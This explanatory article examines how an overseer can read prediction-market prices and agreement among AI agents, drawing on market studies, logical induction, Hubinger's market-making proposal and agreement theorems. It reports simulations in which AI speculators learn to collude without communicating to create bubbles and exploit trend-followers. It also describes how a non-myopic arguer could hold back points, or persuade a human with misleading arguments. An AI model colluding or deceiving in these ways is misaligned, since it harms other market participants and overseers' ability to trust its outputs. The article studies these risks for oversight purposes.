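An overseer who looks at the market with *b* = 0.25 sees a price of 0.79 after the third trade and 0.63 after the fourth, although no agent has changed its mind in between. The average of the first four prices is 0.708, almost exactly the limit value of 0.709. With *b* = 1, the four-price average of 0.671 is slightly further from the limit than the last price is, because it includes the large first swing. The average of the last two prices, 0.665, is closer to the limit than either. Averaging works better when it leaves out the opening trades and includes the same number of turns from each agent.

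*Interpreting prediction markets* (Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid, 2012) gives a more general argument for averaging. In its model, a new trader arrives at each step, with a belief and a budget drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The paper shows that when traders choose their bets in a certain way, the price changes exactly as an estimate does in *stochastic mirror descent*, a machine-learning method for minimising an average loss using one random example at a time. The method's last estimate can be poor, because the last example may have moved it a long way, but the average of all its estimates has good guarantees.

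They simulated a market on whether a coin with a 60% chance of heads would land heads. Each trader had privately seen six tosses. Over 2,000 trades, the price was far from the traders' mean belief after almost every trade, while the running average of the price stayed close to it. They then drew beliefs from a survey about an American election. For a state on which respondents disagreed widely, the average was much closer to their mean belief than the latest price was when *b* was 1. When *b* was 10, the latest price was closer early in trading. For a state on which nearly everyone agreed, averaging helped much less.

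In this model, a larger *b* brings the price closer to the market-clearing price, the opposite of what Dudík and colleagues found, because the two models assume different traders. Dudík and colleagues model a fixed group who keep returning, so the market maker counts as one more participant who always holds to the opening price, with a weight set by *b*. Frongillo and colleagues model an endless stream of newcomers, whose trades eventually outweigh the opening price. The price then mostly reflects recent arrivals, and a larger *b* makes it reflect more of them. A company running a market among ten of its own agents is in the first situation, while a public market with a changing crowd is closer to the second.

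Both arguments for averaging assume that beliefs stay fixed while the price moves. If the price moves because the agents are learning, averaging discards information. In one of Galanis's designs, a contract pays only if three facts are all true. When they are, its price rises from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1. The last price is correct, but the average of the three prices is 0.58.

The pattern of price moves helps tell the two cases apart. In the example with two traders, anyone who knows whose turn it is can predict the direction of the next move and roughly its size, so the price is not a martingale. Repeated reversals of this kind are a reason to average the prices. Without such a pattern, the latest price is the better reading. Tests based on the size of the moves are covered later.

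### What a settled price is an average of

An overseer who can wait will eventually read the limit value, but its meaning depends on the traders and on the rules. *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers* (Sethi and Vaughan, 2015) describes a study by Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected profit, each traded just once. The last price depended heavily on the order in which they arrived, and was fairly stable only when many traders arrived in random order.

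Sethi and Vaughan model a market in which risk-averse traders can trade as often as they like. They prove that the price then converges, but the final price still depends somewhat on the order of trades. In one example, two traders with $10 each put the probability of an event at 20% and 90%, and the price opens at 0.60. It settles at 0.59 if the pessimist trades first and at 0.58 if the optimist does.

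Other examples show how hard it is to read beliefs from trades. A trader who puts the probability at 0.70 buys after a pessimist has pushed the price down, then sells some of her shares at a higher price that is still below 0.70. She sells to reduce her risk, not because she has become less confident. In another market, the price opens at 0.64 and settles at about 0.558, although one trader puts the probability at 0.55 and the other at 0.40. The settled price is higher than either trader's estimate because it still reflects the opening price.

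In simulations, Sethi and Vaughan found that the settled price is close to a weighted average of the traders' beliefs and the opening price. Each trader's belief is weighted by its budget, and the opening price is weighted by the most the market maker can lose. With five traders and logarithmic utility, another common model of risk aversion, the approximation had an average error of less than 1 percentage point. Leaving out the opening price raised the error to 2.3 points.

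The company can use the formula in reverse. Suppose five agents have $15 each, *b* is 20, the price opened at 50 cents and it has settled at 62. The market maker can lose at most $13.86, so the agents' mean belief is about

$$\frac{0.62\times 88.86-0.50\times 13.86}{75}\approx 0.64.$$

The approximation is less good when beliefs are extreme, since the settled price then tends to be more extreme than the average.

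*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) derives the limit for several kinds of trader. With exponential utility, the price converges to a weighted geometric mean of the beliefs, whatever order the agents trade in. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to taking a weighted average of the log-odds. That gives the formula 2/(2 + *b*) in the example, where the two agents contribute log-odds of 2 and 0 with a weight of 1 each, and the market maker contributes 0 with a weight of *b*. Under another common family of utility functions, the order matters, but its effect fades as the number of traders grows.

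The convergence result requires every agent to keep returning to trade. If one stops early, the price still settles, but without the trades that agent would have made later. This could easily happen in a market of AI agents if one reaches its computation limit before the others.

The choice of average changes the result. Without a market maker, the beliefs of 88% and 50% have an average log-odds of 1, or 73%, while their ordinary mean is 69%. Sethi and Vaughan cite a 1999 result showing that traders with logarithmic utility would produce the ordinary mean, weighted by budget. If traders are risk-neutral and stake everything they have, the price only bounds their mean belief. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) cites a result of the economist Charles Manski that a price *p* is then compatible with a mean belief anywhere from $p^2$ to $2p-p^2$. For a price of 62 cents, the range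 is 38% to 86%.

None of these averages is the pooled-information estimate. Suppose both agents started at 50%, agent 1 then read a test result that raised its estimate to 88%, and agent 2 has read nothing. Together they know only the test result, so the pooled-information estimate is 88%. The market settles at 66% or 71%, depending on *b*, because the price also reflects agent 2's 50% estimate, even though agent 2 has no information to add.

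A market can do better if agents learn from one another's trades. Sethi and Vaughan cite a 2012 result by Michael Ostrovsky for risk-neutral traders who start from the same probability and differ only in their information. He showed that, with suitable contracts, the price converges to the estimate they would reach by pooling that information. Whether a settled price averages the agents' opinions or summarizes their evidence therefore depends on whether they work out what earlier trades reveal. Agents who see only one another's choices can end up ignoring their own information. This is less likely in a market because the price can respond to small differences in belief.

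### How accurate prices are on Kalshi

On Kalshi, one trader posts an offer and another accepts it, without an automated market maker of this kind. The displayed price is from the last trade and may no longer be available. Bürgi and colleagues give an example from May 2025, a contract on whether monthly inflation would exceed 0.3%. The last trade had been at 28 cents, but a new buyer had to pay 32.

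They collected prices for 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025. For each contract they took the closing price and, where it existed, the price at the same time on each of the previous ten days. The average gap between price and outcome fell each day as closing approached, and fell steeply on the last day.

This does not show that prices take ten days to settle. Many of the contracts concern things like tomorrow's highest temperature, which become easier to forecast as the time approaches. Even a market with no convergence error would become more accurate as news arrived. Measuring convergence error would require holding the available information fixed, which is not possible in public markets.

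The prices also show a *favourite–longshot bias*: unlikely events happen even less often than their prices imply, and likely events more often. Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Bürgi and colleagues fit a line to the difference between how often an event happened and its price *P*, both measured in cents or percentage points:

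$$\text{difference} = -1.736 + 0.034\,P.$$

At 62 cents the correction is less than half a point, so the overseer could ignore it. At 5 cents it lowers the stated probability by 1.6 points, or almost a third, which matters if the company uses a market to judge rare but serious failures.

The bias appeared at every horizon from ten days to the last trade, in both heavily and lightly traded contracts. More trading time did not remove it, so it is not convergence error. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce it with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. The bias was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

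Some prices are low because buying locks up money, rather than because traders doubt the outcome. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) studied Polymarket, another large prediction market, where a trader's money is typically tied up until the contract pays out. For months, a contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 traded at about 96 cents. A buyer certain of the outcome would have earned 4.2%, but only by locking up the money for most of the year. The price was therefore compatible with near-certainty, even though it appeared to imply a 4% chance that Christ would return.

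In one model, the price of a nearly certain contract is its probability multiplied by a discount that grows with the wait for payment. Correcting for this discount removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency of such contracts to look less certain the further they were from paying out. The discount also creates an exception to the rule that a foreseeable price change signals a mistake. It shrinks as the payment date approaches, so the price drifts upward without new evidence and without anyone having made an error.

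This discount cannot explain most of the bias on Kalshi. At 4.2% a year, a ten-day wait costs about a tenth of a cent on the dollar, far too little to account for losses of 60% on cheap contracts. A company whose agents bet play money for a few minutes can ignore the discount.

### How long an artificial push lasts

If someone moves the price without having new information, other traders can profit by moving it back. How fully they do so directly tests whether a price reflects traders' beliefs or accidents of past trading. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran this test on 817 markets on Manifold, a site whose users bet mostly for status and charity donations. They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by 5 points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and again after 60 days.

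The effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices moved part of the way back, fastest in the first week, but by substantially less than Rasooly and Rozzi had expected. Markets with more traders or more activity were less affected, as were markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, where traders could find an independent estimate. A second experiment, in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

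The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the push. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency, then worth a $2 donation. The result is therefore weak evidence about markets in which millions of dollars change hands. In an earlier racetrack experiment, the effect of large bets that the economist Colin Camerer placed and later cancelled disappeared within about twenty minutes.

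Their theoretical model shows how a push to the price can last even when it changes nobody's beliefs. Eleven traders have fixed beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the price has settled at 0.50. An outsider buys enough to move it to 0.55. The eleven trade against the change, but each has limited money and dislikes risk, so the price moves only about 40% of the way back and settles at about 0.53. This new stable price therefore partly reflects a trade that carried no information.

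A meaningless trade leaves a larger trace if traders take the price as evidence and adjust their beliefs towards it. In the extreme case, they adopt the price as their own belief, and nothing pulls the price back. Anyone designing a market of AI agents therefore faces a dilemma, because the market can pool the agents' information only if they learn from the price, but the more readily they do so, the longer a meaningless trade will affect them.

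The company could run the same experiment on its own market. Unlike Rasooly and Rozzi, it can save the market's state and restart the same agents from it many times, with and without the push. The difference between the average outcomes would show how much of any 5-point movement is likely to persist.

### AI speculators who exploit trend-followers

Grigera Naón describes a product for trading on Kalshi in which an agent turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which code then follows without reconsidering them. A rule can respond to a change in the odds, and customers can use Kalshi prices as a signal for their other investments. This gives people a new reason to manipulate those prices, since someone who cheaply moves a price on Kalshi might set off trades elsewhere.

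Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and their co-author Ji have studied markets in which some traders follow rules that others can anticipate. Luohan Academy's summary of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a simulated financial market with three groups. *Positive-feedback investors* buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but only within limits. The third group is a few informed speculators, which are AI programs that learn by trial and error and plan ahead, choosing each trade partly for its effect on later prices.

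When trend-following was strong, the speculators learned to trade together to create a bubble and then profit from the investors who followed it. They also learned to do the reverse, driving the price below its proper value. They coordinated through the price, without being told to cooperate or being able to communicate. Each program had rules that changed its behaviour when the price crossed certain levels.

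In his paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) warns that such behaviour can make prices less informative and more volatile. He and the same colleagues had earlier found that AI speculators can also collude by trading less aggressively on their information. In noisy markets, the programs reached the same result without needing a strategy, because of a flaw in how they learned. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity".

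In a market like this, a steady price rise is not a sign that evidence is accumulating. Averaging recent prices does not help, because all of them may come from the bubble. The overseer would need to know who is trading and why. These speculators were reinforcement-learning programs in a simulated financial market, not language models trading event contracts. A contract that pays $1 or nothing in thirty days also limits what traders can earn from a bubble, since anyone still holding it then receives its true value, whatever the price has been.

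## Prices and beliefs that move because of reasoning, with no new evidence

Suppose an agent has read every file relevant to the software change and puts the probability of "safe" at 62%. Ten minutes later, without running any tests or opening any more files, it lowers that to 15%. It has worked out that two facts it already had, a removed file lock and a second program that writes to the same file, together imply corrupted data.

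When an agent only thinks further, the pooled-information estimate doesn't change, because a flawless reasoner would have drawn the conclusion at once. The move from 62% to 15% therefore means at least one of those figures summarized the same facts poorly. If a test had failed instead, the pooled-information estimate would have fallen too, and 62% might have been right for the earlier evidence.

### Why an ideal Bayesian never needs to think

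*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody has seen, the uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will resolve it. If the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the uncertainty is logical, and thinking is enough to resolve it.

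Standard probability theory handles only empirical uncertainty. One of its rules is that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7. In formal logic any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and

$$P(1+1=2) \le P(\text{the digit is a 7}).$$

The left side is 1, so the right side must also be 1. A perfect Bayesian is therefore certain of every digit of π without calculating any of them. De Canson, in a philosophy thesis on beliefs about the unobserved, describes a form of Bayesianism in which this logical omniscience is an explicit norm for agents.

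The usual defence of the rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, known as a *Dutch book*. But a bookmaker who finishes a calculation first can offer such bets to anyone who hasn't finished it, so by this standard every real reasoner is irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but consider only bookmakers with limited computing time.

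### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical induction* starts with a slow theorem prover. By day *n*, the prover might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. Each day, a reasoner also sets a price, for every sentence, on a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices are the reasoner's beliefs, and imaginary traders test them.

A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day. It can run for longer as the days pass, but its running time on day *n* can grow only as a polynomial in *n*. Its orders must also change gradually as prices change. Without this rule, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price. If its orders shift gradually from buying to selling, there is always some price at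 which it does neither.

To value a trader's shares on day *n*, consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. Each labelling is a plausible world $\mathbb{W}$, and it gives the trader's accumulated trades $T_1,\dots,T_n$ a net worth. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

$$\left\{\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big) : n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\right\}$$

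has a floor but no ceiling, so that it can gain without limit while risking a limited sum. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so these prices fail the test.

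Valuing shares by plausible worlds also works for sentences that are never proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, their price would measure provability instead of truth. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each. Once the prover shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if nobody ever learns which one is true.

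Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by building one. Their program lists all efficient traders, gives them budgets and merges them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the large trader's trades that day could gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. The large trader can never gain more than $1 in total, so no trader on the list exploits the prices.

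### The price of a distant digit of π

In one example, the reasoner prices a new claim each day that some digit of π is a 7, and each digit is so distant that the prover needs years to reach it. If the reasoner priced every new claim at 50 cents, a trader could profit by knowing only that about a tenth of the digits are 7s. It would sell one share, wait for the prover to settle that claim, and then sell a share of the newest one. On average, it would collect 50 cents per share and pay out 10. A run of early 7s could set it back, but over time its profit would grow without limit. The price of each day's new claim must therefore approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts these digits any better.

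Now follow a single claim from 10 cents. Suppose a partial calculation will first establish whether the digit is odd. If it is, 7 is one of five possibilities and the price goes to 20 cents; if it isn't, the price goes to zero. The expected next price is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 cents, so the price behaves like a martingale although nobody is going to observe anything. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version. For any series of sentences $\phi_n$ that an efficient program can write down, and any later day $f(n)$ from a broad class of schedules,

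$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)-\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big]\to 0,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_n$ is the price on day *n* and $\mathbb{E}_n$ the reasoner's own expectation on that day.

A flawless reasoner would have assigned each claim a probability of 0% or 100% from the start. The convergence error of the 10-cent price is therefore 10 points for about nine claims in ten and 90 points for the rest. Ten cents is a good price for anyone who can't do the calculation in time, but it doesn't distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

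### Guarantees without a date

The criterion guarantees, among other things, that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader who held at most one share could buy low and sell high forever.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems go to 1, refuted sentences go to 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive sentences is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute settle strictly between 0 and 1. A price that stays at 30% forever may therefore be as settled as it can get.

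Logical inductors also learn simple patterns before the prover can confirm them. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though no general proof of this exists and each run takes far longer than the last. For large enough *n*, the price of "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to 1 by day *n*, long before that run finishes. The prices of the three outputs will then add up to nearly 1, even if the inductor can't predict which one will occur.

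Among claims priced near 80%, the share that are true converges to 80%, if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of how it might not. Claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the claims in a group are true or false together, depending on the parity of one digit that is hard to compute. A price of 50% is right for every claim. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 claims are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. A company that checks its agents against a thousand past questions about the same piece of code could be misled in the same way.

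None of these results bounds the error of a particular price on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone sets every price on the 23rd day to zero, the sequence is still a logical inductor, because one bad day can't yield unlimited profit. They also prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do in general. One could search for a proof and, in parallel, for a price still outside its margin after the computed day. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem settles below 1.

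The overseer can calculate the sampling error of a vote tally, but has no comparable formula for the error caused by unfinished reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. A few agents trading for ten minutes fall far short of the logical induction criterion, since they try only a handful of the strategies it covers.

### Rational change without an observation

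Logical induction is an example of radical probabilism, the view that a rational change of belief need not begin with an observation known for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this view in papers including *Radical probabilism (prospectus for a user's manual)* (1992). In 2020, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, developed it as an account of agents that also learn by thinking longer.

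On this account, an agent may change its probabilities without observing any event that would justify the change under Bayes' rule. Almost any change can still be written as a Bayesian update on an imagined event, called *virtual evidence*. Moving from 62% to 80% multiplies the odds by about 2.45, the same factor as a passed trial of the software change. The overseer therefore can't tell from the readings alone whether a trial passed or an agent thought harder.

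The rule against foreseeable drift still applies when beliefs move through reasoning alone, as long as the agent trusts the process that will produce the later estimate. Demski's agent trusts only the results of reasoning it regards as sound, though he concedes that this is his interpretation and doesn't follow from the axioms. For example, a logical inductor trusts its future prices as mathematically defined, but not whatever a faulty computer might display tomorrow. Likewise, if the overseer knows that the agents are about to read the same weak argument ten times, expecting their estimates to rise is no reason to raise the estimate now.

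The company can separate the two kinds of movement by restarting its agents from a saved state, as in the test for artificial price pushes, but with the files and test results frozen. Because no new evidence arrives, any consistent shift must come from further reasoning or from the agents' influence on one another.

### A price for what a person will finally believe

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes using this kind of movement to train AI systems. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the arguer, then writes whatever will push the human's view furthest from that forecast. The predictor is given the argument and forecasts again, and the cycle repeats until the forecasts stop changing. The human then reads all the arguments and gives a final answer. Training rewards the predictor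 for forecasting that answer and the arguer for moving the forecast. After training, the developers keep only the predictor.

The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being traded. Suppose "yes" costs *p* and the trader can change its probability to *q*. Each dollar spent has an expected profit of

$$\frac{q}{p}-1 \ \text{ on "yes"}, \qquad \frac{1-q}{1-p}-1 \ \text{ on "no"}.$$

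At a price of 62 cents, a trader who buys and then raises the probability to 80% has an expected gain of 29 cents per dollar, while one who bets against and then lowers it to 44% has an expected gain of 47 cents. A trader who can influence the outcome therefore looks for the action that moves the probability furthest, though the rewards differ somewhat between the two directions. If the price stays stable despite this incentive, it already reflects every such action, including those nobody has taken. In Hubinger's scheme the actions are arguments, and a stable forecast should be the human's view after hearing all of them.

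Suppose a predictor gives a 62% chance that a reviewer will call the software change safe. The arguer points out the missing file lock, and the forecast drops to 15%. The arguer then shows that the two programs never run at the same time, and the forecast rises to 85%, its limit value, and stays there. The 15% was a bad forecast of that value. A fully trained predictor would have foreseen both arguments and started at 85%, even though the reviewer would have been alarmed after reading only the first. An early forecast is therefore meant to estimate the limit value rather than the reviewer's current opinion, and its accuracy depends on the predictor's training.

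Both models must be *myopic*, meaning that each optimizes only its reward for the current step. Otherwise the arguer could hold back the second point to earn more from a larger swing later.

### If the process stops too soon, or never stops

One commenter on the proposal asked what happens if training always ends after a fixed number of rounds. The predictor then learns to forecast the human's opinion at that point, which may be "essentially random" if the human is still far from a considered view. The commenter's example is an educated person in 1690 asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger answered that he intends the process to run until it converges, but he couldn't say what the predictor would do with a question that takes longer to converge than any in its training.

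Another commenter's example shows how large the gap can be. A human estimates how many heads there are among 1,000 coins, 540 of which landed heads. The predictor and the arguer can both see every coin, but the human sees only those the arguer reveals and counts each unseen coin as half a head. The human's estimate therefore starts at 500. After ten rounds that each reveal one random coin, it ends between 495 and 505. The best forecast of that final estimate is about 500.4, even though the predictor can see that the answer is 540.

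The commenter also doubted that training would lead the predictor to the truth, because the arguer earns something by revealing random coins but nothing if the predictor reports the true count from the start. Hubinger replied that an arguer that considers its effect on the predictor's training isn't myopic in the sense he requires. The commenter then asked how to train a myopic one, and Hubinger suggested possible methods but couldn't guarantee they would work.

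The forecasts may never settle, because the arguer may always be able to find something that changes the human's mind, even when the current answer is right. For example, it might present two of 100 numbers, 20 and 30, claim it picked them at random, and conclude that all 100 add up to about 2,500, when it had picked two of the largest and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger expects that a rebuttal will usually exist and that a trained predictor will allow for it, but the rebuttal still has to fit within the length of the exchange.

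That length can be a serious limit. If each argument can add only two numbers, checking a sum of 1,024 numbers takes about a thousand arguments. A debate between two AI systems takes about ten, because at each step the judge follows only the half of the sum that the debaters dispute. Hubinger suggested that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller sums, but then errors can support each other. If the predictor gives 8 for 2 + 5, then 2 looks right for 8 − 5, and vice versa, so the forecasts could settle on both errors.

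### When stability is misleading

Even a properly converged forecast only describes what the human would believe. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may persuade people more than any true argument, even after those people have heard every reply. He hopes that letting the arguer question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings would expose deliberate lies.

Another objection is that the arguer's first message might persuade the human to stop reading. Later arguments would then have no effect, and the forecast would hold steady. An overseer who saw only the forecasts could not tell whether the human had stopped reading or had heard every argument. The overseer could find out by checking whether the human had read the later arguments.

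Later work has done little to settle these questions. In a small 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes showed that freely available language models can play the roles. Holmes did not implement the training, so the project can't show whether a trained predictor's stable answers would be right. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), language models trade as they present either new evidence or new steps of reasoning. Both can move the same price, so an overseer would need the record of what each model contributed to tell their effects apart.

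## When agreement among agents is evidence that they are right

Two agents have each looked into the software change. Both raised their probability of "safe" from 62% to 80% after reading that a trial on a few machines had passed. The overseer's screen shows the same agreement whether they read about the same trial or two independent ones. If they read about the same trial, they know no more together than either knows alone, and the pooled-information estimate is 80%. If they read about two independent trials, each pass multiplies the odds by 2.45, and the pooled-information estimate is 91%.

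### Why ideal agents cannot agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Robert Aumann (1976) proved that two people who start with the same probabilities must agree on the probability of an event once their opinions about it are common knowledge. Opinions are *common knowledge* when both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

The proof starts with all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. Agent 1's private information sorts them into groups, and in every group agent 1 would state the same probability, say 70%, since otherwise the figure would not be common knowledge. If the event has a probability of 70% in every group, it has a probability of 70% across all the situations. The same argument applies to agent 2's groups and figure. Both figures equal the event's probability across the same set of situations, so they must be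 the same.

Two agents can know each other's opinions and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely states, the event is {1, 4}, and the true state is 1. Agent 1 can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and gives the event a probability of 1/2. Agent 2 can tell only whether the state is 4, and gives the event 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure, but agent 2 can't be sure that agent 1 knows agent 2's figure. Agent 2 thinks the state might be 3, in which case agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's figure was 1/3 or 1.

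The theorem has three premises. The agents need a *common prior*, which means they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. They must report their probabilities honestly and trust each other to do so. They must also be fully rational, which includes inferring what another agent must have seen from what it said and having the logical omniscience of a perfect Bayesian.

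Another of Aumann's examples shows how hard that inference can be. Two people start out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and says 1/3. Each can infer the other's toss from these figures, so both move to 1/2. But if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, the inference is harder, because 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads in four tosses. They may then need several exchanges to agree.

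### Agreement in four announcements

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that if two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible observations take turns announcing their current probabilities, updating after each announcement, they will agree after a finite number of announcements.

For example, suppose an error has nine equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 9, and the software change is to blame if the cause is 3 or 4. The actual cause is 1. Agent A's logs show whether the cause is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Agent B's logs show whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Each agent knows how the other's logs group the causes, but can't see those logs.

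An overseer who sees only the transcript can do no better than the outsider's estimate, which is the probability a rational observer would assign if they knew the prior and how the logs work but had read neither log.

| Announcement | What it rules out | Causes still possible to the outsider | Outsider's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 2/9 |
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where A would have said 0 | 1 to 6 | 1/3 |
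| B: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where B would have said 0 | 1 to 4 | 1/2 |
| A: 1/3 | 4, where A would have said 1 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |
| B: 1/3 | Nothing more | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |

Agent A says 1/3 twice because B's announcement gave it no new information, though an overseer might conclude that A had ignored B. A's repetition changes B's mind because it rules out cause 4. A repeated number can be informative, as the unchanged price was in Galanis's market.

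The agreed figure of 1/3 is also the estimate the agents would reach by pooling their information, since the two logs together leave only 1, 2 and 3 as possible causes. The estimate is still inaccurate, because the change is not to blame. Agreement theorems can show at best that the agents have used what they know.

After each announcement in the table, the outsider's estimate equals the number just announced. This holds whenever honest, rational agents with a common prior take turns. The speaker knows everything in the transcript and possibly more, so the outsider cannot improve on the speaker's figure. An overseer of such agents should therefore adopt the latest announcement rather than an average. But agents in a debate usually answer at the same time, before hearing one another's latest answers, so the outsider has to combine their figures. For example, an outsider who knows that the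 two agents at 80% read independent trials should immediately estimate 91%.

An overseer can use a related result to test whether real agents meet Aumann's premises. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If both meet the premises, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%, not the 10% or 15% he might move to out of politeness. Likewise, when one agent in a turn-taking pair announces 90%, the other's replies should average 90% over many such questions. If they average 20%, at least one premise fails.

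### How long agreement can take

Aaronson had suspected that ideal agents might disagree simply because the conversation needed to resolve their differences would be absurdly long. He proved otherwise. Two agents who take turns announcing their probabilities need at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages before the chance that they differ by more than ε is at most δ. To agree within 25 points three-quarters of the time, they need at most 64 messages. To agree within 10 points 95% of the time, they need at most 2,000. The bound is the same whether each agent has read one page or a million.

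The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all situations the prior allows. As agents learn, their estimates spread out towards 0 and 1, which raises this average. While they still disagree by more than ε with probability above δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so disagreement that large must end within 1/(δε²) messages. A similar bound holds, with a larger constant, if each agent says only whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to the outsider's.

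Aaronson also constructed questions on which taking turns requires almost 1/ε² messages. The debates among language models described earlier stop after two to five rounds, so his bound offers little assurance about them. The chance of agreement in his bound is also calculated under the agents' own prior, which may not match reality. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) therefore states Aumann's theorem for a prior that is common and correct.

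Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational agents can repeat the same conflicting figures any number of times and then suddenly agree. Four decades later, their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) proved that almost any finite sequence of probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two rational agents. The only exception is a sequence in which one agent says 0% or 100% and the other doesn't immediately agree.

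In one example, two agents take turns estimating a probability. The first four estimates are all 25%, and then both agents say 75%. The first estimate reveals nothing, because the agent would have said 25% whatever it had seen. Each of the other three rules out observations that would have led the agent to say 0% or 100%. Once enough possibilities have been ruled out, the next agent changes its estimate to 75%.

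An overseer who saw four identical figures could easily have thought this conversation had settled. But conversations between rational agents can't often go this way. The outsider's estimate is a martingale, so it can climb from 25% to 75% in at most a third of cases, and under the prior in this example the whole sequence has a probability of about 7%. One odd transcript therefore proves little about whether the agents are rational, but many such transcripts can be strong evidence that they aren't.

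### Agreement that pools nothing

Suppose the software change is unsafe exactly when two services have different settings. Each setting is independently "on" or "off" with equal probability. Agent A sees only one service's setting, and agent B sees only the other's. Whatever they see, both agents put the probability of "unsafe" at 1/2.

The agents agree at once on a probability of 1/2, and their agreement is common knowledge. The outsider's estimate is also 1/2, and exchanging further probabilities will never change it. Yet an estimate based on the agents' pooled information would be either 0 or 1, and one sentence from each agent would reveal which. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a *false consensus* in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*.

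Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis considered it rare for agents to agree without pooling all their information, and proved that a single exchange pools everything with probability 1. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong illustrates why. Two agents each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the results match. Both say 1/6, which reveals nothing about their rolls. If the dice are slightly uneven, with the chances of the six faces ranging from 16.4% to 17.0%, each roll leads to a different estimate, so an agent that says 17.0% reveals its roll.

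The result therefore depends on agents reporting and reading probabilities exactly. Agents that round to the nearest percentage point would report 17% for most of the faces, again losing most of the information. False consensus may be much more common among agents that communicate in rounded numbers.

### Substitutes and complements

Whether agreement indicates accuracy depends on how the agents' pieces of information relate. Two pieces of information are *substitutes* if each is less useful once the other is known, and *complements* if each is more useful. Two trials of the same change are typically substitutes, since the second adds less than the first. The two settings are complements, because either one is useless without the other.

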